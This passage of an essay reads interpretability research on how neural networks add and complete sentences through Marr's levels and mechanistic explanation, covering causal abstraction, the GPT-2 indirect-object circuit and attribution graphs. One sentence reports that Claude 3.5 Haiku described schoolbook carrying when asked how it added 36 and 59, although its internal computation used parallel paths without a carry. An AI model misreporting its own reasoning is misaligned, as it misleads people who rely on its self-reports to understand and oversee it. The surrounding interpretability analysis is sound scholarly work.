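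Now suppose the next column reads the carry less reliably. It always writes 6 when all three units are on, but only 90 percent of the time when two are on. Given that the carry is 1, the probability of a 6 is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.925. That probability rises to 1 if we learn that the pattern is 111 and falls to 0.9 if we learn that it is 110. The carry no longer screens off the pattern completely, and a theory that includes only carries can't explain why some patterns lead to more mistakes.

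This kind of autonomy doesn't require brains to have causal powers that their organized parts collectively lack. Piccinini argues that brains have no such powers, as Colombo notes in *Neurocognitive Mechanisms*, a review of the same book. A classicist can agree, because screening off concerns which facts still make a difference once we know others. Robertson's account is compatible with reduction for the same reason.

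The screening-off test also gives the two sides a common way to decide which details to include. A neural detail belongs in the explanation if it still makes a difference once the psychological facts are known. Piccinini would keep the causes that make the most difference, but the Notre Dame reviewer complains that we can't tell from this which neural details improve an explanation. An economist who explains inflation by growth in the money supply gains nothing by describing the gears of the printing presses. Boone and Piccinini accept that good explanations leave out irrelevant details. They cite Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse, which explains changes in voltage by changes in how easily the membrane conducts charge, without describing the channels that cause those changes.

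Adding detail can still leave an explanation unfinished. Woodward (2018) recalls in *Explanatory autonomy* that the physicist Richard Feynman said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave. An explanation has to show what the behaviour depends on, even if the behaviour follows in principle from a theory. Somebody who knew every weight in a network but couldn't say why the network carries would be in a similar position.

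However, this kind of autonomy belongs to particular facts, not to whole theories. Robertson points out that evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate without mentioning quantum mechanics, but that explaining how they navigate seems to require it. Similarly, a carry might screen off the underlying pattern when we explain which digit a child writes, but not when we explain how long the child takes or what mistakes follow brain damage. A classical theory could then fully explain the digit but still need facts about the network to explain the timing and the mistakes.

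Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore can't assume that the details of a network don't matter. They would have to show this for each kind of behaviour by holding the symbols fixed and changing everything else. McCoy and colleagues came close when they replaced a language model's representations with tidier ones that kept the symbolic pattern. The model's accuracy hardly fell, so once the symbols were fixed, most of the remaining detail in the representations made little difference to its answers on the tasks they tested.

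## Interpretability research read through Marr's levels

Anyone with access to an artificial network can read and edit every number inside it, which is why McCoy and colleagues could hold a model's symbols fixed and change the rest. Interpretability researchers use that access to work out what a trained network does with its input. They run the network on chosen examples, record its activations, and look for features (properties that the network encodes) and circuits (connected parts that produce a behaviour). Then they switch parts off or overwrite activations to see how the output changes. Some of their findings concern what a network computes, and others concern how it does so or which weights are responsible, so Marr's levels are an obvious way to sort them.

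### Filling the three levels

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), Hamrick and Mohamed recommended Marr's levels as a way to locate disagreements. Two researchers who argue about whether a language system needs syntax trees may really disagree about whether language serves to structure thought or to communicate. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues pointed out that critics of interpretability were raising problems that neuroscientists had already faced. They suggested looking for what stays the same across levels and using findings at one level to limit the hypotheses at another. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues sorted the tools for studying brains and networks by level.

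Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe the levels most fully in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to a sum.

| Level | What Ku and colleagues put there | For a model given "36 + 27 =" |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The training objective and the ideal solution | Predict the text that comes next, which is usually 63 |
| Algorithmic | Representations and processes, inferred from errors and similarity judgments | How the model encodes 36 and 27 and gets from them to 63 |
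| Implementational | Artificial neurons, weights and circuits | Which units and connections do this |

An analysis at the computational level, the top row, can predict mistakes. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so they should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where its frequency shouldn't matter. When GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when the answer was 29. Ku and colleagues presume this is because people write "30" more often.

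The training objective is only part of what Marr wanted at this level. It explains what shaped the network, but researchers still have to discover which function the trained network computes. Given lists of letters, GPT-4 clearly did not compute how many letters they contained. Other authors come close to leaving out the "why" altogether, describing the top level in a way that a table of inputs and outputs would satisfy. For example, He and colleagues call it "computation/behavior", and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, equates Marr's top level with its own "behavioural level".

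Marr's levels are questions, and looking inside a network can answer an algorithmic one. The table could suggest that all such work is implementational, because it also puts circuits at the bottom, while the methods in its middle row involve only a model's answers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats work inside the network as algorithmic, dividing it into finding out what the network's states represent and what procedure operates on them. Ku and colleagues themselves say that neural networks blur the line between the lower two levels.

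### Weights or chips

Marr's implementational level covers the physical device, which for a language model would seem to mean the chips it runs on. The model's weights are numbers that an engineer can copy from one make of chip to another, and a person could do the same multiplications on paper. Because the weights don't depend on a particular physical medium, on a strict reading they belong to a description of the procedure.

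That reading is correct but not very helpful. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that without some interpretation, we could say only that a network's vectors are its representations and its calculations from input to output are its algorithm, which is equally true of a network that adds and one that translates French. The same paper defines implementation as realization in "a physical or software medium", which allows weights to count as implementation. Ku and colleagues go further and call artificial neurons the physical substrate.

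In McClamrock's version of the levels, one can ask Marr's three questions about any layer of processing, so there is no need to choose between the weights and the chips as the implementation. The weights implement a procedure for adding, and the chips implement the arithmetic that the weights require. Which layer matters depends on what needs explaining. Researchers can usually ignore the chips when explaining why a model answers 63. But chips store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order in which a chip adds the terms. Occasionally this changes a model's output, and only facts about the hardware explain why.

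The difference between chips may matter more for some questions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* divides Marr's implementational level into three, one of which covers a system's intrinsic causal structure, because theories of consciousness disagree about whether that structure matters. For the networks discussed below, "implementation" means weights and units.

### Addition on a circle

The best-studied example is addition modulo a prime number. A network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

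An embedding matrix, which is a table of weights, turns each number into a vector. An attention layer combines information about the two numbers, a layer of 512 units processes it, and an output matrix gives each of the 113 possible answers a score. The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds angles. It does this on several circles at once. On each circle, neighbouring numbers are separated by an angle *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. For inputs *a* and *b*, the procedure on one circle is as follows:

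1. The embedding matrix supplies cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*), which give the positions of *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. The attention layer and the 512 units produce the position of the sum:
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
 sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output matrix computes
 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)
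 and adds up the results from all the circles.

The last cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. A clock face, which adds modulo 12, shows why one circle isn't enough. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and three hours is 90 degrees. They add up to 390, which is 30 degrees past the top, so the answer is 1. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 12 and 2 score cos(30°), about 0.87. A second circle with *k* = 5 puts the same neighbours 150 degrees away, where they score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives the right answer 2, its neighbours 0, and every other wrong answer at most 1. With 113 numbers, the neighbours on one circle can be much closer, and the network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

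Nanda and colleagues checked the account using ablation, which means removing part of a network's activity and measuring the effect on its loss, the error that training reduces. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except them lowered it by 70 percent. Of the 512 units, 433 closely fitted a formula with a single frequency. Replacing the activity of all 433 with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent and did not change accuracy. The output matrix depends almost entirely on ten patterns of activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Without those patterns, the network did worse than random guessing.

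In Marr's terms, the function is addition modulo 113, the algorithm represents numbers as angles and adds them, and the embedding matrix, units and output matrix implement it. The training run also illustrates how little behaviour can reveal about an algorithm. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorized them. Over the next 8,000 passes, its results on both training pairs and new pairs hardly changed, but internally it was gradually shifting from memorization to the angle-based algorithm. It began to get new pairs right only after that.

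The formulas in step 2 require multiplication, and it remains unclear how the network does this. Nanda and colleagues showed that the units' joint activity contains the right products, but they did not isolate the computation that produces them.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks add in another way. They called the procedure described above the "clock" and trained similar transformers to add modulo 59, one standard and one with constant attention, which always gave the two inputs the same weight. The constant-attention transformer seemed to use a different procedure, which they called the "pizza".

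The pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but takes their midpoint instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 each add up to 1. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre, which passes between 12 and 1 and between 6 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

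The two procedures give different scores on a circle:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is large when the inputs are close together on the circle and small when they are far apart. For the right answer on a clock face, it is 0.97 when the inputs are 12 and 1, 0.26 when they are 10 and 3, and 0 when they are exact opposites. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. A network can compensate by using additional circles on which those numbers aren't opposite.

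Zhong and colleagues tested for this factor by isolating one circle at a time. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula then accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. This network answered 33 percent of the pairs correctly with one circle and 91 percent with three. It failed completely at certain distances between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts, whereas the standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on distance.

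If this is right, the two networks compute the same function and represent numbers the same way, and differ only in procedure, like adding decimal digits from right to left or all at once.

### One algorithm at a coarser grain

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both, so the two remainders together identify the number.

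This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no such factors, but the networks seem to do something similar. Each unit responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle. Neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another, so when the network adds up the support from all its units, the right answer has the most. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They trained transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers, and found that replacing the units' activity with fitted sine waves did not reduce accuracy over a wide range of training settings.

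They call this an abstract algorithm, a template that leaves some steps open, but in an appendix they place it at Marr's computational level. That seems wrong, because the template describes how a network adds. The network chooses a few frequencies, supports sets of nearby answers, and combines that support. A computational description would fit any network that adds modulo 59, including one that had memorized a table. The template is better seen as a coarse algorithmic description, with the clock and the pizza as finer ones. Rumelhart and McClelland had already suggested that the algorithmic level has many sublevels.

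Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, and examined all the units of one frequency together. In both networks, the input to these units formed a flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as the pizza algorithm does. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock doesn't occur naturally in practice. The discs are good evidence about the first stage of processing, but Zhong and colleagues also found differences in the final scores, and two networks can begin in the same way and diverge later. Whether two such networks use the same algorithm depends on how finely one describes the steps.

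The coarser account does help explain the missing multiplication. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), each unit's contribution to the choice of answer is biased by its position on a circle, and these biases cancel out when the units' positions are varied enough. The network can then be right every time, even though no single unit computes the sum.

### How language models add

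General language models aren't trained only on sums, so they might add in a messier way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models of six to eight billion weights add two numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. In the sum 36 + 27, 36 is six tenths of the way round the circle that repeats every 10, and 27 is seven tenths. Together they make 1.3 turns, so the last digit is 3. On the circle that repeats every 100, they make 63 hundredths of a turn. Unlike the six rules for column addition, this procedure has no carrying step.

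In GPT-J, one of the models, attention copies both numbers to the position where the answer will appear, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's activations for the new number with a helix fitted to the original number. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21 on average. Using the original number's real activations raised it by 8.34, while a fitted curve without circles raised it by only 3.09. But they could not isolate how the model combines two helices into a third, the same step missing from the account of the small transformer.

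Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models and two versions of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one unit in the smaller Llama model is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other units respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Using an automatic procedure, the researchers assigned 91 percent of the most important units to such patterns. Switching off the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on sums that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from a starting level of about 95 percent. It had less effect on other sums.

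These accounts are more similar than their titles suggest. A unit that responds to even numbers has a response that repeats every 2, as one of the circles does, and a unit that responds to a range of results could be responding to a position on the line or on the largest circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important units in GPT-J have responses that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. The same units could therefore be described individually as heuristics or together as parts of a helix.

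The accounts do disagree about whether the model first represents the sum and then reads the answer from it. The helix for the sum in GPT-J is evidence that it does, although the same evidence was weaker for Llama. Nikankin and colleagues also contrast heuristics with algorithms, but by Marr's standards a collection of heuristics is an algorithm, since it has representations and a procedure. They deny that the models have a *general* method. Voting alone doesn't rule one out, because the small networks' units also vote and can add modulo 59 without mistakes. The gaps in the language models' votes are better evidence against a general method. For example, a unit that usually responds to an even first number may fail to respond to 226.

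Both studies used models that take in a number such as 226 as a single piece of text. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time. The model starts on the left, so before writing a digit it has to compute the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The amount coming into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds add up to 5, so with the carry the first digit is 6.

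Wen and colleagues found that the model's activations vary smoothly with that exact amount, 1.51, as well as with the carry. They propose that the model estimates the amount with some noise and then rounds it down. The model could then mistake 1.98 for 2 and produce a digit that is too high by one. Its mistakes do cluster near such thresholds. The model thus resembles the imaginary network whose state is sometimes halfway between two carries. For most sums, "carry 1" is an adequate description, but it leaves out what explains the errors. The noise is still a hypothesis, since much of the evidence comes from reading the activations rather than changing them.

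### Swapping a value between runs

An algorithm that gives the same answers as a network might still be wrong about how the network reaches them. Causal abstraction tests whether the algorithm's steps correspond to anything in the network. Researchers intervene on both and compare the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the method to a 2021 paper by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

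Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (*x* + *y*) + *z*, with *x* + *y* represented by a certain group of units. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activations of the group, which should represent 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.
3. Do the same in the algorithm, which now computes 9 + 3 = 12.
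4. Check whether the network also answers 12.

If the network instead outputs 15, the group may represent the sum of all three numbers. If it outputs 9, the group may represent only *x* (4 + 2 + 3) or only *y* (1 + 5 + 3). A swap from a run on 4, 7, 6 would distinguish these two possibilities.

Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

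accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree ÷ all swaps tried

If they agree after 940 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 94 percent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is.

The test is about realization, because if the hypothesis is right, the network represents 9 by having those activations. Different patterns can realize the same value. For example, *x* + *y* is 3 for both 1, 2, 3 and 0, 3, 3, so swapping the group's activations between those two runs should not change the output.

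A network can represent a value without giving it its own units, as with the 4 in the network that stored only a sum and a difference. Distributed alignment search looks for weighted combinations of units that represent a value and swaps those. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), researchers used it in 2023 to match Alpaca, a language model with seven billion weights, to algorithms with two true-or-false variables.

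This makes it possible to test the implementation claim, which neither side could do in 1988. If a network implements the six rules for addition, some part of its state must realize the carry. Inserting the carry from 36 + 23 into a run on 36 + 27 should make the network output 53.

### Passing too easily

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* argues that causal claims in this field depend on assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. One is that inserting activations doesn't switch on a part of the network that was previously inactive. A more basic problem is that more than one algorithm may be consistent with a successful test.

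In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions so they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could match the same network, and that a single algorithm could match several parts of it.

Suppose, for example, that a network has three units holding *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3, and an output unit that adds all three at once. Raising the first two units by 3 each changes *x* + *y* from 3 to 9 and the output from 6 to 12, as (*x* + *y*) + *z* predicts. Raising the last two by 3 each changes *y* + *z* from 5 to 11 and the output again from 6 to 12, as *x* + (*y* + *z*) predicts. Both algorithms pass every such test, although the network doesn't add any two of the numbers first. The tests identify values that the network's state determines, but not the order of the steps, which an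 algorithmic explanation should include. For this reason, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

The other problem comes from the mapping between activations and values. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they matched language models with random weights to an algorithm with 100 percent accuracy, even though the models could not do the task.

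For example, suppose that every input leaves a different pattern in a network's units. A complicated mapping could use the pattern to identify the input, compute *x* + *y* itself, and, to change that value to 9, choose whichever pattern makes the network output 12. The network would pass the test even though the mapping had done the addition. This is an old worry about defining computation by mappings, and most researchers avoid it by allowing only simple mappings, such as the weighted combinations in distributed alignment search. Sutter and colleagues reply that this restriction assumes networks encode information in a simple way, an assumption that itself needs evidence. The representation of numbers on a helix already shows that a value such as 36 need not lie along a single straight line.

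Geiger, Harding and Icard defend the approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They hold that causal abstraction explains what it is for a system to implement a computation, and that what the system's states represent is best studied together with generalization and prediction. A mapping is informative if it helps researchers predict what the network will do in cases they haven't examined. For example, researchers could fit the mapping on sums of small numbers and then test swaps on larger ones. A mapping that only recorded which pattern produces which output would fail this test.

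This is a good answer to the most extreme cases, including most mappings onto a random network. It is less decisive when a powerful mapping has learned to add, because the mapping could then generalize as well as the network does. It also doesn't help us choose between (*x* + *y*) + *z* and *x* + (*y* + *z*) in the three-unit network, because both predict every new sum and every new swap correctly. We have to look at how the units are connected to learn that this network adds all three numbers in one step.

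## Interpretability research read through levels of mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network's units are connected, which is part of explaining its mechanism. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), language researchers had used "mechanism" for the way a network implements an algorithm, as Marr's levels suggest, but "mechanistic interpretability" takes its name from causal mechanisms. If the field explains mechanisms in Craver's sense, the parts it identifies should meet his criterion that each part's activity takes place within the activity of the whole and contributes to it.

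### From the model to a single head

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and a block of ordinary units. The model keeps a vector for every word in the text, and the heads and units read from these vectors and add their results to them. An attention head moves information between words. At each word, it assigns weights to that word and the earlier ones, and copies information mainly from the words with the largest weights.

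The parts that researchers name, from largest to smallest, are the model, the circuit, the head or group of units, and the feature. But not every step down in size is a step down a level of mechanism. Going from the model to the circuit for one behaviour mostly means leaving out parts that are irrelevant to that behaviour, as an engineer leaves the plastic case out of an account of an adder. The circuit realizes the behaviour rather than being a component in it, because the circuit's organized activity is all there is to the behaviour. A circuit can still be a component in something larger, as when a model uses its addition circuit to solve a word problem.

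An attention head is one level below its circuit because it performs only part of the circuit's computation. The head is itself made up of parts one level further down. One pair of weight matrices determines which words the head attends to, and another pair determines what it copies from them.

An attention head is part of the network's computation, not part of a chip. A chip can do the multiplications for one head and then use the same transistors for another, just as a serial adder uses a single one-bit adder four times to add four-bit numbers. Engineers can also divide one head's computation among several chips. Craver requires a component to lie within the whole in space and time, but a head has no fixed place in the hardware. The criterion still applies if "within" means that the head's operations are among those that make up a run of the network.

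Layers are stages of processing rather than levels of mechanism, even when later layers detect more complex things than earlier ones. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The circuit has about 50,000 weights and covers five early layers. Units that respond to simple patterns of light and dark feed units that respond to lines, which feed units that respond to curves. The researchers who found the circuit wrote that lines "are composed into curves". A short line in a picture can be part of a curve, but the unit that detects the line is part of an earlier stage of the circuit, not part of the unit that detects the curve.

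### A circuit for completing a sentence

One of the most thoroughly studied circuits completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small does this. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark.

Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher score than the subject's name 99.3 percent of the time. The average gap was 3.56, and a gap that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the subject's. The model writes the right name less often than it scores it higher. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent, presumably because the model can also continue with some other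 word, such as "the".

A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that together do something close to this.

| Class of heads | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
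| Induction heads | Find the same position by using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are out of action |

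Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer with a technique they call path patching. To test whether a head affects the answer directly, they ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Then they reran the original sentence, but substituted the head's activity from the second run on the direct route from the head to the output. For three heads, the name movers, this greatly reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. For two others, the gap grew, so those heads normally push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

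Wang and colleagues next asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Path patching identified four S-inhibition heads, which reduce attention to the subject ("S"). Patching the heads that feed those four showed what information they pass on. When the patched activity carried altered information about where the repeated name first occurred, the gap shrank at least 88 percent as much as it did when the S-inhibition heads themselves were patched. When the patched activity came from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, the effect was less than 8 percent as large. The heads therefore mostly pass on the name's position rather than the name itself.

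The account also predicts that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should lead it to prefer the wrong name. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day" before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent for the ordinary sentences. Repeating "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4 percent.

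To check whether the circuit is sufficient, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the other heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps whatever is the same in all of those sentences and removes information about which name is repeated. They used averages instead of zeros because later parts of the network may rely on the heads' usual output. The circuit's average gap was within 0.46 of the full model's, so it kept 87 percent of the performance.

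This test left all the blocks of ordinary units in place. Knocking out any one block after the first did little harm, but knocking them all out made the task impossible. The 26 heads are therefore components of the mechanism that completes the sentence, but not the whole of it.

### Patching and recording

These experiments match both halves of Craver's mutual manipulability test. Knocking out or patching a head and measuring the change in the answer is a bottom-up experiment. Changing the sentence and recording a head's activity is a top-down experiment. If John and Mary swap roles, for example, the name movers should attend mainly to "John". Across the test sentences, an average of 59 percent of their attention went to the right name.

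Recording alone can mislead, because a part of the network may contain information that the network doesn't use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar result in people. Researchers can tell what category of object someone is seeing from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object.

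Intervening alone can also mislead. Knocking out a head shows that it matters but not what it does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at knockouts, they would have known that the duplicate token heads matter, but not whether those heads pass on a name or a position.

Researchers can test mechanisms more finely in artificial networks than in worms or mice. Silencing a nerve cell usually affects everything the cell connects to, while path patching changes one connection and leaves the others alone. Path patching can therefore show that a prompt influences the answer through a particular attention head. Critics of mutual manipulability said the worm experiments could not establish the equivalent for a nerve cell.

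### When other heads take over

Wang and colleagues expected that knocking out all three name movers would ruin the model's performance, but the gap fell by only 5 percent because other heads had begun to copy the right name. The researchers selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two favoured the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

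A bottom-up experiment can make an important part look almost irrelevant. The name mover heads do most of the copying in the intact model, but removing them barely affects its performance because other heads then take over the copying.

Whether the backup heads count as components depends on which activity is being explained. They contribute little to how the intact model completes a sentence, but they are essential to its ability to do so despite damage. Craver's criterion treats these as two activities, each with its own components, so researchers can apply it only after specifying which activity they mean. Listing 26 heads in "the circuit" obscures this distinction because the list combines components of both.

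Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test that takes backups into account. Suppose a model has two separate paths that each give the right answer. A circuit with only one of the paths will perform as well as the model, but if an experimenter knocks out that path, the circuit fails while the model continues to work. A complete circuit should match the model after every such knockout. For any set of heads *K* in the circuit, this difference should be small:

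|gap for the circuit without *K* − gap for the model without *K*|

The circuit of 26 heads did well when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the difference was as large as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original gap. The model must therefore contain relevant parts that the circuit leaves out. Performance alone couldn't reveal this, because a simpler circuit without the backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's gap, closer than the full circuit did.

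Knocking out several parts together can also reveal how they are organized. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice preparing to move. When researchers briefly silence the relevant brain area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovers, but not when they silence it in both halves. This suggests that each half can restore the other. They also note that the amount of compensation in a network varies with the input, so the effect of a knockout depends on both the part removed and how the rest of the network responds.

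A part can also belong to more than one mechanism. Induction heads were already known to help models continue repeated sequences. If a model has seen "A B" and then sees another "A", these heads can help it predict "B". In GPT-2's circuit, other heads use their output to locate a name. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, deliberately produced this kind of sharing. They trained a small model to add six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger model, and trained that model on 80 percent subtraction and 20 percent addition. The larger model then used the inserted addition circuits for both operations. A single tree of parts can't describe such a model, because its hierarchies for addition and subtraction share parts.

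### How a model adds 36 and 59

The GPT-2 circuit explains little about the blocks of ordinary units, which are hard to interpret because many units respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in two papers in 2025, deal with this by replacing the units. The researchers train a second network to reproduce what the blocks do. It has far more units than the original, but only a few are active at once, so each tends to have a meaning people can recognize. The researchers call these new units features. They used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model.

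The second network only approximates the original model, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original model's run, and they add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, so that the final output matches the original exactly. With attention fixed, the total input to a feature is a sum of positive and negative contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the correction terms. The researchers draw these contributions as arrows and remove the weak ones, which leaves a graph small enough to read.

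For "36+59=", the graph has parallel paths. On one, features for numbers close to 36 and close to 60 activate a feature for sums of around 92. On another, features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate what *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* calls a "lookup table" feature, which promotes answers that end in 5. Neither path is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This procedure doesn't involve carrying a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the usual schoolbook method with a carry.

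The two paths are good candidates for components of the addition mechanism because they work at the same time, each does something different from adding, and the answer depends on both. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside explicit sums, for example when the model works out the year of a journal article from the journal's volume number. To test its role, the researchers suppressed this feature in several such contexts and activated the one for 9 and 9 instead. The answers shifted towards numbers that end in 8, as expected if the model uses these features to find the last digit.

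The researchers run these checks in the original model because the graph describes the replacement model. In another experiment, they had to activate the synonym feature at about four times its normal strength to make the model give a synonym when the prompt asked for an antonym. Craver and colleagues require artificial stimulation to match the activity that normally occurs. An intervention this strong shows that the feature can control the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the feature normally does.

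The method leaves a lot unexplained. Before the corrections, the best replacement network for a smaller, 18-layer research model chose the same next word as the original for only about half of the prompts. The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, adds that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts. The method also takes attention as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. The GPT-2 circuit has nearly the opposite gap, because it explains attention but leaves out the ordinary units.

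### Are features parts?

A replacement network has a separate unit for each feature, but the original model doesn't. Many researchers think networks store features in superposition, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as representing many more than *n* features in a layer with *n* dimensions.

Two units, for instance, can represent three features if each feature has its own direction:

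A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only B is active, the units hold −0.5 and 0.87. Another part of the network can test for a feature by multiplying each value by the matching number in that feature's pair and adding the results. This gives 1 for B and −0.5 for both A and C, so discarding the negative results leaves only B. When A and B are active together, the units hold 0.5 and 0.87, and both features register at only about half strength. The arrangement therefore works best when features are rarely active at the same time.

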